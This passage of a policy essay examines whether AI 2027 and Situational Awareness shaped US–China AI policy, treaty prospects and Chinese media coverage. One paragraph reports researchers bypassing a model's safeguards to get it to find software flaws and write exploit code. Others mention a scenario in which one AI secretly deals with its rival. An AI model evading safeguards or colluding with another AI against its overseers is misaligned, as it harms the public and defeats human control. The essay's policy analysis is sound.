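Some critics of *AI 2027* take the vice president's answer as proof that the warning failed, because one of the most powerful people who could have read it came away talking about China. Others think the answer was very good news. They point out that American officials have treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, and usually think of AI as something like drones, where the only question is how to stay ahead. They see some movement away from that view in a vice president who doesn't dismiss a pause and asks a reasonable question about whether China would join it.

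Both sides probably overestimate the story's influence. Douthat brought up a pause, so we know only that Vance didn't reject the idea when asked. The fear Vance expressed also doesn't match the plot. Americans don't end up under Chinese AI in either ending, though the narrator warns that a pause could help China. In the race ending, China's leader even offers to pause, which answers Vance's question. Vance may have forgotten this, or he may not believe that a real Chinese leader would do it. Either way, he seems to have feared China before reading the story.

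Vance's earlier record points the same way. When he joined Trump's ticket in 2024, Welch wrote in a profile for ChinaTalk that Vance wanted above all for America to be strong and thought Europe's loss of industry had helped China and Russia. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," a line that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. China signed the summit's declaration in favor of safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States didn't, according to Fortune (2025). "I don't know" is a softer position than the one he took in that speech. But people are often more candid in a long conversation than in a speech to foreign governments, so the change may have nothing to do with what he read in between.

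### What Vance said later

In 2026, a real model had a more visible effect on the administration than any story. Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited security flaws on its own, and Vance held a conference call with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology executives (TheWrap, *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*). Platformer reported that officials who had been dismissive of AI safety a year earlier were reconsidering.

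That didn't convince Vance that AI would take over. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Vance told reporters that Americans shouldn't be scared. He found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and compared it to a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He did want Congress and the White House to agree on rules, as long as the rules kept America ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026).

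Two weeks later, Vance said more bluntly that many Americans imagine Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that turns nuclear weapons and robots against humanity, and "that's just not gonna happen." In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he says the danger comes from people who build AI carelessly, and names hacking as the most obvious harmful use so far. He would rather try competition and existing product liability law before adding "a massive new regulatory regime."

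Carelessness causes the disaster in *AI 2027* too, but Vance seems to have faulty products in mind, not an AI with its own goals. Sixteen months after the interview with Douthat, he still wanted to beat China, as he had before reading the story, and he rejected the part about AI taking over. This supports the critics who say the warning failed, but does little to support the stronger claim that the story made him more hawkish.

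### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on what economic ties with China mean for national security. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Aschenbrenner had made his case for a government AGI project five months earlier.

Some people who follow AI policy think he probably influenced the commission. Others say the ideas were circulating before he got involved, and that he picked up many of them from the AI safety movement. The movement had spent years telling people that AGI was close and would be immensely powerful. Its harsher critics say that, predictably, some of those people decided to build AGI before anyone else could. Its defenders answer that the claim was probably true, that everyone would have noticed eventually, and that many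 safety researchers did keep quiet, without much benefit.

We can't tell from the name "Manhattan Project" where the commission got the idea, because the comparison was at least seven years old by 2024. Transformer cites a New Yorker report about meetings Altman had with American intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and asked for billions of dollars in government money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The recommendation may echo *Situational Awareness*, but the best evidence for this is the timing. *AI 2027* and Gladstone's report had not yet come out, so they can't have influenced it.

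### The AI Action Plan

The timing makes it more plausible that *AI 2027* influenced the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published three months later, in July 2025. The plan's first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI." A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai told Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

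Apart from this language, the Plan has little in common with *AI 2027*. Officials proposed removing regulations, building data centers faster, discouraging state AI laws and having the government, especially the military, buy more AI. These proposals are much closer to what companies had been asking for. OpenAI's comments on the Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI sent them to the White House in March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out.

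Several of Trump's officials also reject the story's premise that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." An official who thinks this is unlikely to be persuaded by a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The administration also later loosened chip controls, which doesn't fit the story either. The Plan echoes the scenarios' race language, but that language was already widespread.

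### The hearing on stolen AI

The clearest link between a theft-centered text and Congress is Yusuf Mahmood's testimony of April 16, 2026, to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee had invited Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), praises *Situational Awareness* for predicting how important security would become and for identifying China as an adversary. It also repeats a claim from Gladstone's report, published less than a year earlier, that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. Gladstone had heard this from anonymous insiders. Mahmood also repeats the report's joke about the leading Chinese AI lab.

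However, these are three of more than 60 footnotes, and Mahmood could have made nearly the same case without the work of Aschenbrenner and Gladstone. He cites OpenAI's February memo to the committee five times. He also draws on Anthropic's accusations about distillation, the Linwei Ding case and an assessment by American intelligence agencies that China hopes to dominate AI by 2030. The committee had already concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very likely distilled OpenAI's models unlawfully.

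One passage does sound like *AI 2027*. Mahmood warns that China might respond to its shortage of chips and talent by forcing its AI companies to pool their resources and then nationalizing the industry, which would make its spies and hackers better at stealing from American companies. The Chinese government does much the same in the story. But Mahmood supports the warning by citing news reports about cheap electricity for data centers and vouchers for computing power, not *AI 2027*. He may have read the story or reached the same conclusion from the same facts.

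Mahmood is hawkish about researchers from China. He reports that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and argues that Chinese law leaves those who are Chinese citizens "little choice" but to help Beijing's spies. His proposals are milder, and include security standards for AI companies, a task force against distillation, protection for whistleblowers and $50–100 million a year for the government office that tests AI models. Many people who worry about AI escaping control would support most of these. He mentions the commission's Manhattan Project only to say that American AI does better under private competition, so he admires Aschenbrenner's predictions but doesn't adopt Aschenbrenner's main proposal.

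### Race talk before the scenarios

Transformer's account begins in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon published a sponsored article comparing the moment to the space race. The next year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

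Policy took longer to change. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Trump's American AI Initiative of 2019 wasn't aimed specifically at China. His administration was then competing with China by other means, such as restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans." It asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

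The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, 20 months before *Situational Awareness* came out. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, prepared the way for them with a speech that fall tying advanced computing to national security. Some critics call such controls a declaration of hostility and think they did more than anything else to start an arms race.

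Even the belief that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world had reached the White House before *AI 2027* was published. It spread after the release of ChatGPT, which Transformer attributes largely to think tanks and to people who moved from them into government. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded several of these organizations and is also Transformer's main funder. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's top officials about AI had come back to China. The scenarios and the policy therefore draw on some of the same sources, and would resemble each other even if no official had read a scenario.

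Companies, meanwhile, were citing competition with China to fight regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes one in which the screen turns red, a voice says that "China has a darker vision of AI," and the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square appears. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, May 2026) calls China "an all-purpose bogeyman" for people who oppose slowing AI down. It mentions a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a threat.

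The head of American Edge has also claimed that Chinese propaganda is turning Americans against data centers, which Capelouto treats as far-fetched. Chinese bots also stir up Americans against AI in *AI 2027*. But American Edge is a lobbying group that wants more data centers, so it could have come up with this claim without the scenario.

### How much could the stories have added?

The scenarios can't have given Washington the idea of a race, and they probably did little to strengthen it. They could more easily have influenced what people thought the race was about. A congressional aide who already wanted to beat China might learn from Aschenbrenner that a model's weights are worth protecting, or from *AI 2027* that a few months' lead could matter enormously. The April 2026 hearing suggests that the texts had some influence of this kind, mostly on security. The evidence is strongest for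 *Situational Awareness*, which came early and was later cited with approval by a witness before Congress. *AI 2027* had a famous reader, but no law, order or budget is known to have resulted from it.

It is also hard to say how much more hawkish Washington has become. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. Trump rejected calls for more oversight that month (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026), but he also agreed to a dialogue with Xi. House Speaker Mike Johnson still made the old argument that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026, citing Reuters).

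Abdullahi (2026) reports in *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* that China rejected the American executives' calls to slow down, which is also a discouraging answer to Vance's question from 2025. But those calls came from companies, and China might respond differently to a government that offered to stop too.

Comparing Washington before and after *AI 2027* wouldn't show whether the story made it more hawkish, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model about ten weeks earlier, in January 2025. Costigan writes that the headlines "sharpened the China hawks' claws." Even if speeches in Congress were more hawkish that spring, a researcher would have to separate the story's effect from that of R1, which performed about as well as some American models.

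Drafts and emails from the commission would be much better evidence, since they could show who proposed the Manhattan Project and what that person had been reading. Vance's staff could say whether *AI 2027* changed any advice they gave him. Researchers could also look for policies that copy an unusual detail from one of the stories. For example, if officials drafted an order like the one in *AI 2027* that gives OpenBrain its competitors' computing power, at least one of them had very likely read it.

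To test the effect of the theft itself, researchers could give some congressional aides the full story and others a version in which DeepCent catches up through its own research, then ask both groups about export controls and talks with China. If the answers were the same, critics would have to attribute any harm to another part of the story.

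## Does guarding against theft leave room for cooperation?

An American official who believes that China will steal America's best AI model could respond by protecting the weights better, keeping foreign researchers away from them, cutting China off from chips, sabotaging Chinese data centers or negotiating. Some of these responses would frighten the Chinese government much more than others, and some would make it harder to reach an agreement to slow AI development.

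### Securing the weights

Better security is the least threatening response to the risk of theft, because it only stops China from stealing models. Chinese companies can also protect their own models the same way.

Guarding against theft may even make restraint easier. A country that is ahead can use its lead to check that its AI is safe, but only if its rival can't copy the AI in the meantime. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China already had the leading model's weights, the pause would gain much less time. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has little time for such checks, partly because the theft has helped DeepCent catch up.

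But a government with a secure lead doesn't have to use it to make AI safer. In the race ending, the president turns down a treaty because America is winning. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who thinks this way will want to keep every month of the lead. People who defend security as a way to gain time for safety would be more convincing if they said in advance how much of the lead they would give up and who could make the government keep that commitment.

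Security could also worry China by cutting off information. Spies inside an American company can see whether it is close to a breakthrough. If the company shuts them out, Beijing has to guess, and a nervous government may guess the worst. That is a reason to give China some other way to follow American progress, though not a reason to let spies copy the weights.

### Screening researchers

In *AI 2027*, an insider helps the thieves, so companies have good reason to check the people who can access their model weights. Checks on individuals needn't alarm China or hinder an agreement. Excluding people because they are Chinese is much more hostile, and American AI could lose a large part of its workforce.

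The figure Mahmood quoted to Congress, that 38 percent of top researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, is for 2022. Most of the established researchers in this group have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked at 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had gone back to China and three had moved elsewhere. Sheehan found it "honestly quite surprising" how well America had kept them, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

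Newer figures look worse for the United States. A study by the think tank Carnegie China found that China employed 41 percent of the world's leading AI researchers in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 46 to 34 percent (The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). Both findings can be true, because America can keep nearly everyone who has settled there while fewer new people come. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* attributes China's rise to Chinese researchers increasingly choosing to work at home.

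*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) traced the careers of people who contributed to DeepSeek's research. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also went back to China. These numbers are a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers leave America, since anyone who works with a Chinese company is more likely than most to live in China. But they do show that some very accomplished people took American training home. The 80 contributors who had had an American affiliation were the most cited group in the study, and most now work in China.

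It is hard to say how much of this is due to fear of theft. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI, describes how the China Initiative, an American campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, put pressure on Chinese researchers. But China's AI industry has also become a much better place to work. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) adds that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. A March 2025 survey of over 1,600 researchers in the United States found that about three quarters were considering leaving, but it covered scientists of all nationalities, and many people who consider leaving never go.

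Whatever the cause, pushing these researchers out is a poor way to protect secrets. Aschenbrenner worried that someone could explain a key recipe in an hour-long call, and a researcher who moves to Beijing has much more time than that to explain it to colleagues. An agreement would also need people who know both countries' AI companies and speak both languages.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government briefly barred foreign nationals from using two of the strongest American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. The order came three days after the release and covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including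 Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

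The order concerned a way around Fable's safeguards, not stolen weights. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found the workaround and used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do all of this too. If so, the government was keeping foreigners away from an ability that they could get from China.

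The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised to let the government test its most powerful new models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an "uneasy truce."

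This is the closest real counterpart so far to the clearance rule in *AI 2027*, though the order applied to British and Canadian employees as much as Chinese ones. It could still have a lasting effect on hiring. American law can treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export, even if the employee never leaves the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that this rule could apply to foreign staff who use a controlled model only indirectly, through a company's internal tools. Some companies may decide it is simpler not to hire foreigners for work involving such models.

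A rule like this would also have to change before the two countries could test each other's models, because Chinese inspectors are foreign nationals. As Anthropic describes the order, it would have cut off access even for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards.

### Chip controls

Export controls don't prevent theft, but they limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. They raise China's fears more than good security does, because they hold back Chinese companies whether or not those companies have stolen anything.

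Controls can still be part of an agreement. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, include them in a draft treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that keeps chips and chipmaking equipment away from anyone who might build superintelligence outside the deal.

American controls aimed at China could make such a treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues count on tracking new chips as they leave the factory, which is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. But the controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, because they were trying to "build out their own chip stack." He thought they were probably many years behind.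 If they succeed, inspectors will have to count chips from factories that China controls.

For now, the shortage gives Washington something to bargain with. It could offer to sell more chips if China accepted monitoring, which would also meet Ding's objection that China can't agree to monitoring on chips it isn't allowed to buy. This would work only if American officials were willing to give up some of the controls.

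### Sabotage

The president in *AI 2027* answers the theft with cyberattacks, and Gladstone recommended offensive operations against Chinese AI projects. Sabotage would frighten China more than the other measures would, because China couldn't tell whether an attack on its data centers was a punishment or the start of a war. Sabotage would also encourage China to scatter and hide its chips, making them harder for inspectors to find and monitor.

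The draft treaty allows its members to disrupt a project heading toward superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure aren't enough. But its members have agreed in advance on what nobody may build. A president who retaliates for theft isn't enforcing an agreed rule, and the other side will probably deny having stolen anything.

### Negotiated limits

A limit on AI development lowers both sides' fears if each can check that the other is complying. The draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so training it today would break the treaty.

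Theft is a serious problem for a limit of this kind. If a company trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before the treaty began, anyone who stole it would have a model trained with 100 times the permitted computation, without a training run that inspectors might notice. Leaked research is also a problem, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation, so a limit that is safe today may be too high in a few years. The risk of theft is the best argument for protecting weights before signing a treaty. The same argument applies to publishing weights, so Chinese companies would have to stop giving away their strongest models.

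The usual reply is that the openness inspectors need conflicts with the secrecy security officials want. In *AI 2027*, this conflict contributes to the failure of the June summit, where China won't let the Americans examine DeepCent-2's weights. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. They also want inspectors to interview researchers and hear from whistleblowers, because banned research may leave few physical traces. A company that fired suspected whistleblowers for security reasons, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would remove witnesses whom inspectors need to verify a treaty.

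How serious the conflict is depends on what inspectors have to see. To enforce a limit on training, they mainly need to track chips and what the chips are doing, which in principle they can do without copying anything. A treaty is therefore fairly easy to combine with secrecy about weights but much harder to combine with secrecy about research, which is partly why the AI Futures Project later proposed total research transparency.

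A treaty might even have to protect some spying. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to help find hidden chips, and they want the agreement to accommodate this. The arms control agreements of 1972 set a precedent by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's spy satellites. Washington and Beijing could similarly tolerate spies who count chips while treating the theft of model weights as a violation.

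### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks it is a mistake to make everything depend on one well-guarded AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If technology advances that fast, he argues, people should be able to protect themselves much better too.

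He starts with the biological weapons that kill most people in the race ending. He thinks better ventilation and air filters could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by a factor of three and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a total factor of 18 if the effects multiply. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so these measures would be about enough to stop measles from spreading. He is similarly optimistic about hacking, because software developers could use AI to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. He wants everyone to have an AI that is loyal to them as a defense against AI that manipulates people.

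If Buterin is right, the theft of a model would be less of a disaster, and Washington would have less reason to panic. He also thinks a large lead is itself dangerous, because nobody could resist the leader's AI if it were misaligned. He therefore wants AI abilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, and considers the idea that America must race to beat China more dangerous than its supporters do. He still favors slowing down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He points out that much of the technology for securing hardware would also help verify such a treaty, so work on security could make cooperation easier.

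Some defenses, such as air filters in American schools, give China little reason to fear them. AI that finds software flaws is harder to share because attackers can use it too, so Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders. In June, they and everyone else lost access to it.

Buterin admits that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline, but he expects superhuman AI later than 2027. Some people think no defense would work against a superintelligence, just as the best human chess players have no chance against a good chess program. Buterin also expects the world's second-strongest AI to help protect people from the strongest. A balance of power between AIs protects people only if some of the AIs are on their side, and in *AI 2027* the second-strongest, which belongs to DeepCent, secretly makes a deal with its American rival.

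### What official talks produced in 2026

American accusations of AI theft and official talks about AI both increased in 2026. In the spring, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the memo among the tensions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, along with sanctions on Chinese firms. The visit went ahead. Transformer cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent seemed an unlikely negotiator, since he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

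Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the Beijing summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. The first concrete results came in September, when Xi visited Washington and the two governments agreed on the "super intelligence" dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

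On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

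On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations by itself. He said they hadn't discussed the spying allegations connected with the chipmaker Nvidia, which were in the news at the time. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but its account of his remarks on AI doesn't mention the military agreement. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects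 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Accusations of theft didn't stop the talks, which grew from a rumor in the spring to an agreed dialogue and warning channel by the fall. That counts against the strongest version of the critics' fear, that talk of Chinese theft makes cooperation impossible. But most public accusations concerned distillation, which is much less alarming than the theft in *AI 2027*. If China took the weights of America's best model, Washington might well break off talks.

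The accusations may also have kept the agreements modest. As of early December, neither country has publicly agreed to limit AI training or to let the other inspect its data centers. American companies and officials had many other reasons to oppose such limits, so no one can say how much difference the accusations made. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

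## How did readers and officials in China respond?

Chinese technology writers began summarizing *AI 2027* within a day of its release in April 2025, and many of them took China out of the story. The best record of those first days comes from two users of the forum LessWrong, jeanne_ and eeeee, in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025). They searched Chinese news outlets, video sites, forums and blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for anything they had missed. They then analyzed nine items, all from April 4 to 7:

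| Item | Known reach | What the writers did with the China plot |
|---|---|---|
| Article by AI Era, on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Cut it from the timeline |
| Thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Argued about it openly |
| Podcast excerpt on the video site Bilibili | 844 views | Stopped before the part about China |
| Video summary on Bilibili | 105 views | Kept most of it, but skipped the protests in China |
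| Post on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter | Unknown | Mentioned the race briefly |
| Liu Wei's blog | Unknown | Kept it, including the theft |
| Post on Juejin | 24 views | Kept it, including the theft and Taiwan |
| Post on Tencent News | One like, one comment | Kept only a line about China "awakening" |
| Post on the site Yumiok | Unknown | Left it out |

AI Era's article probably reached the most people, because the account has millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat and two mainstream sites republished it. The headline described a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The timeline had eight entries, starting with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025. AI Era left out mid-2026, when China's leader commits himself to the race, and February 2027, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2. For March, it said only that Agent-2 was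 "born".

Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations. The podcast excerpt covered the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander and ended before a section called "Race with China." jeanne_ and eeeee suspect an editorial choice. But the excerpt also left out everything else after the fourth section, including a discussion of whether superintelligence can transform science, so whoever added the Chinese subtitles may have stopped there.

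The blogger on Juejin called his post "A Science Fiction Article" and retold the plot more faithfully than anyone else in the study. jeanne_ and eeeee think the label let him get away with writing about stolen models and Taiwan. With 24 views, the post may also have been too obscure to attract attention. Liu Wei also covered the theft and the Chinese AI's secret deal with its American rival, but he called China by a nickname, "East Big." His blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use inside China, so he may live elsewhere.

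The nine items aren't all independent reactions. Several of the writers described *AI 2027* as 76 pages long, when it has 71, so they probably copied from one another.

### The argument on Zhihu

Zhihu users wrote at least 36 answers in three days before the site locked the thread. They repeatedly complained that *AI 2027* was biased against China. One asked why former OpenAI employees hate China when, by his count, Chinese immigrants make up 28 percent of the company. Others thought *AI 2027* was an attempt to influence American policy disguised as a forecast.

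Not everyone on the thread was angry. A user called Hu Yiming objected to the scenario's treatment of China and of chip controls, but also questioned its assumptions about how hard alignment is and warned against developing AGI in secret. Another user took the scenario more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

A commenter on the LessWrong post blamed the theft plot for much of the hostility. Since DeepSeek's success, he wrote, people have believed that China can innovate, so a story in which it has to steal weights offends Chinese readers' pride and sounds like more "China bad" noise. He thought a story about Chinese companies competing with good models of their own, which is also closer to events so far, would have worked better.

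A few Zhihu users responded to *AI 2027* by writing that China should "reunite with Taiwan" or be tougher on the United States. Critics of the scenario fear this reaction. But nationalists say such things on Chinese forums about many subjects, and nobody knows what these users thought before they read the scenario.

### Can censorship show what Beijing thinks?

The *AI 2027* website itself was open to readers in China without special software, although one of its endings has the Communist Party losing power in a coup. jeanne_ and eeeee suggest that outsiders could learn something from this. If the government came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they would expect it to do three things:

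- block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those about competition with China
- control what people in China write about AGI more tightly
- promote an official account of China's AI abilities and ambitions.

If the scenario kept circulating freely, AGI was perhaps not yet a priority.

The first difficulty with this idea is that outsiders don't know who made the cuts. AI Era's writers may have made them out of caution, an editor may have made them, or officials may have given instructions. jeanne_ and eeeee think self-censorship is most likely and warn against reading too much into a single article.

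The lack of blocking is just as hard to interpret. Commenters pointed out that Chinese censors work from a list of banned sites and can take months to add even popular ones, so they may never have noticed *AI 2027*. Another commenter wrote that Chinese leaders could be taking AGI very seriously in private while little about it appeared on the public internet. A block would also be hard to interpret, because censors have reasons to remove a story about a coup and Chinese spies even if they think superintelligence is nonsense. A better test would be whether censors suddenly started removing foreign texts about AGI that don't mention China, because then the subject itself would have become sensitive.

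### A larger study a year later

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, repeated the exercise on a larger scale during a fellowship at GovAI. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), he examined 61 sources from mainland China about four American texts: *AI 2027*; *Situational Awareness*; *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence; and *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI risk that Dario Amodei published in January 2026.

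He found a much bigger audience than the early study suggests. He estimates that Chinese articles about *AI 2027* had more than a million readers in total, and so did articles about Amodei's essay. Articles about *Situational Awareness* had hundreds of thousands, some of whom came a year later, when Aschenbrenner's investment fund did well and Chinese writers became curious about him.

Most of the coverage was calm. In 85 percent of the sources, the writers took no position on the text they described. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant," although he describes the Communist Party as a threat in that essay and has long campaigned for chip controls. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

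This is consistent with the angry Zhihu thread from 2025. Writers who summarize a text for a technology audience have little reason to attack it, but their readers may still be furious in the comments.

Chinese writers left out material about China, though less often when covering *AI 2027* than when covering Amodei's essay. About 60 percent of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned US–China competition, compared with 18 percent of those on the essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of the essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities." Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these choices, partly because their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

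Duff sees no sign of an official line on transformative AI in China, so he is optimistic that Western warnings about losing control of it can still reach Chinese developers and, through academics and journalists, the people who write regulations. He does not show that any of these texts led an official or developer to change course.

By September 2026, at least one Chinese journal was printing the hostile parts. It translated a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The technology site Huxiu republished the translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a title that presents the report as a rare admission of failure by American hawks. The editors told readers that the text was an American projection, not objective fact, and asked them to read it critically. They also said that hawks use such threats to lobby the American government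 into suppressing China.

### What the ministries said

No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on *AI 2027*, but the government has said a lot about distillation. In early September 2026, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Two ministries replied on September 9, in quite different tones.

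Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters she hadn't read the reports. She said she hoped the United States would refrain from making unfounded accusations, and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), she also said both countries should work together more on AI.

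The Ministry of Commerce was harsher. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it punished Chinese companies. The spokesperson also said that distillation is a normal practice and that some American companies have distilled Chinese models. This is a reasonable defense of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts Anthropic described in February. The spokesperson still offered constructive talks on AI and pointed out that Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

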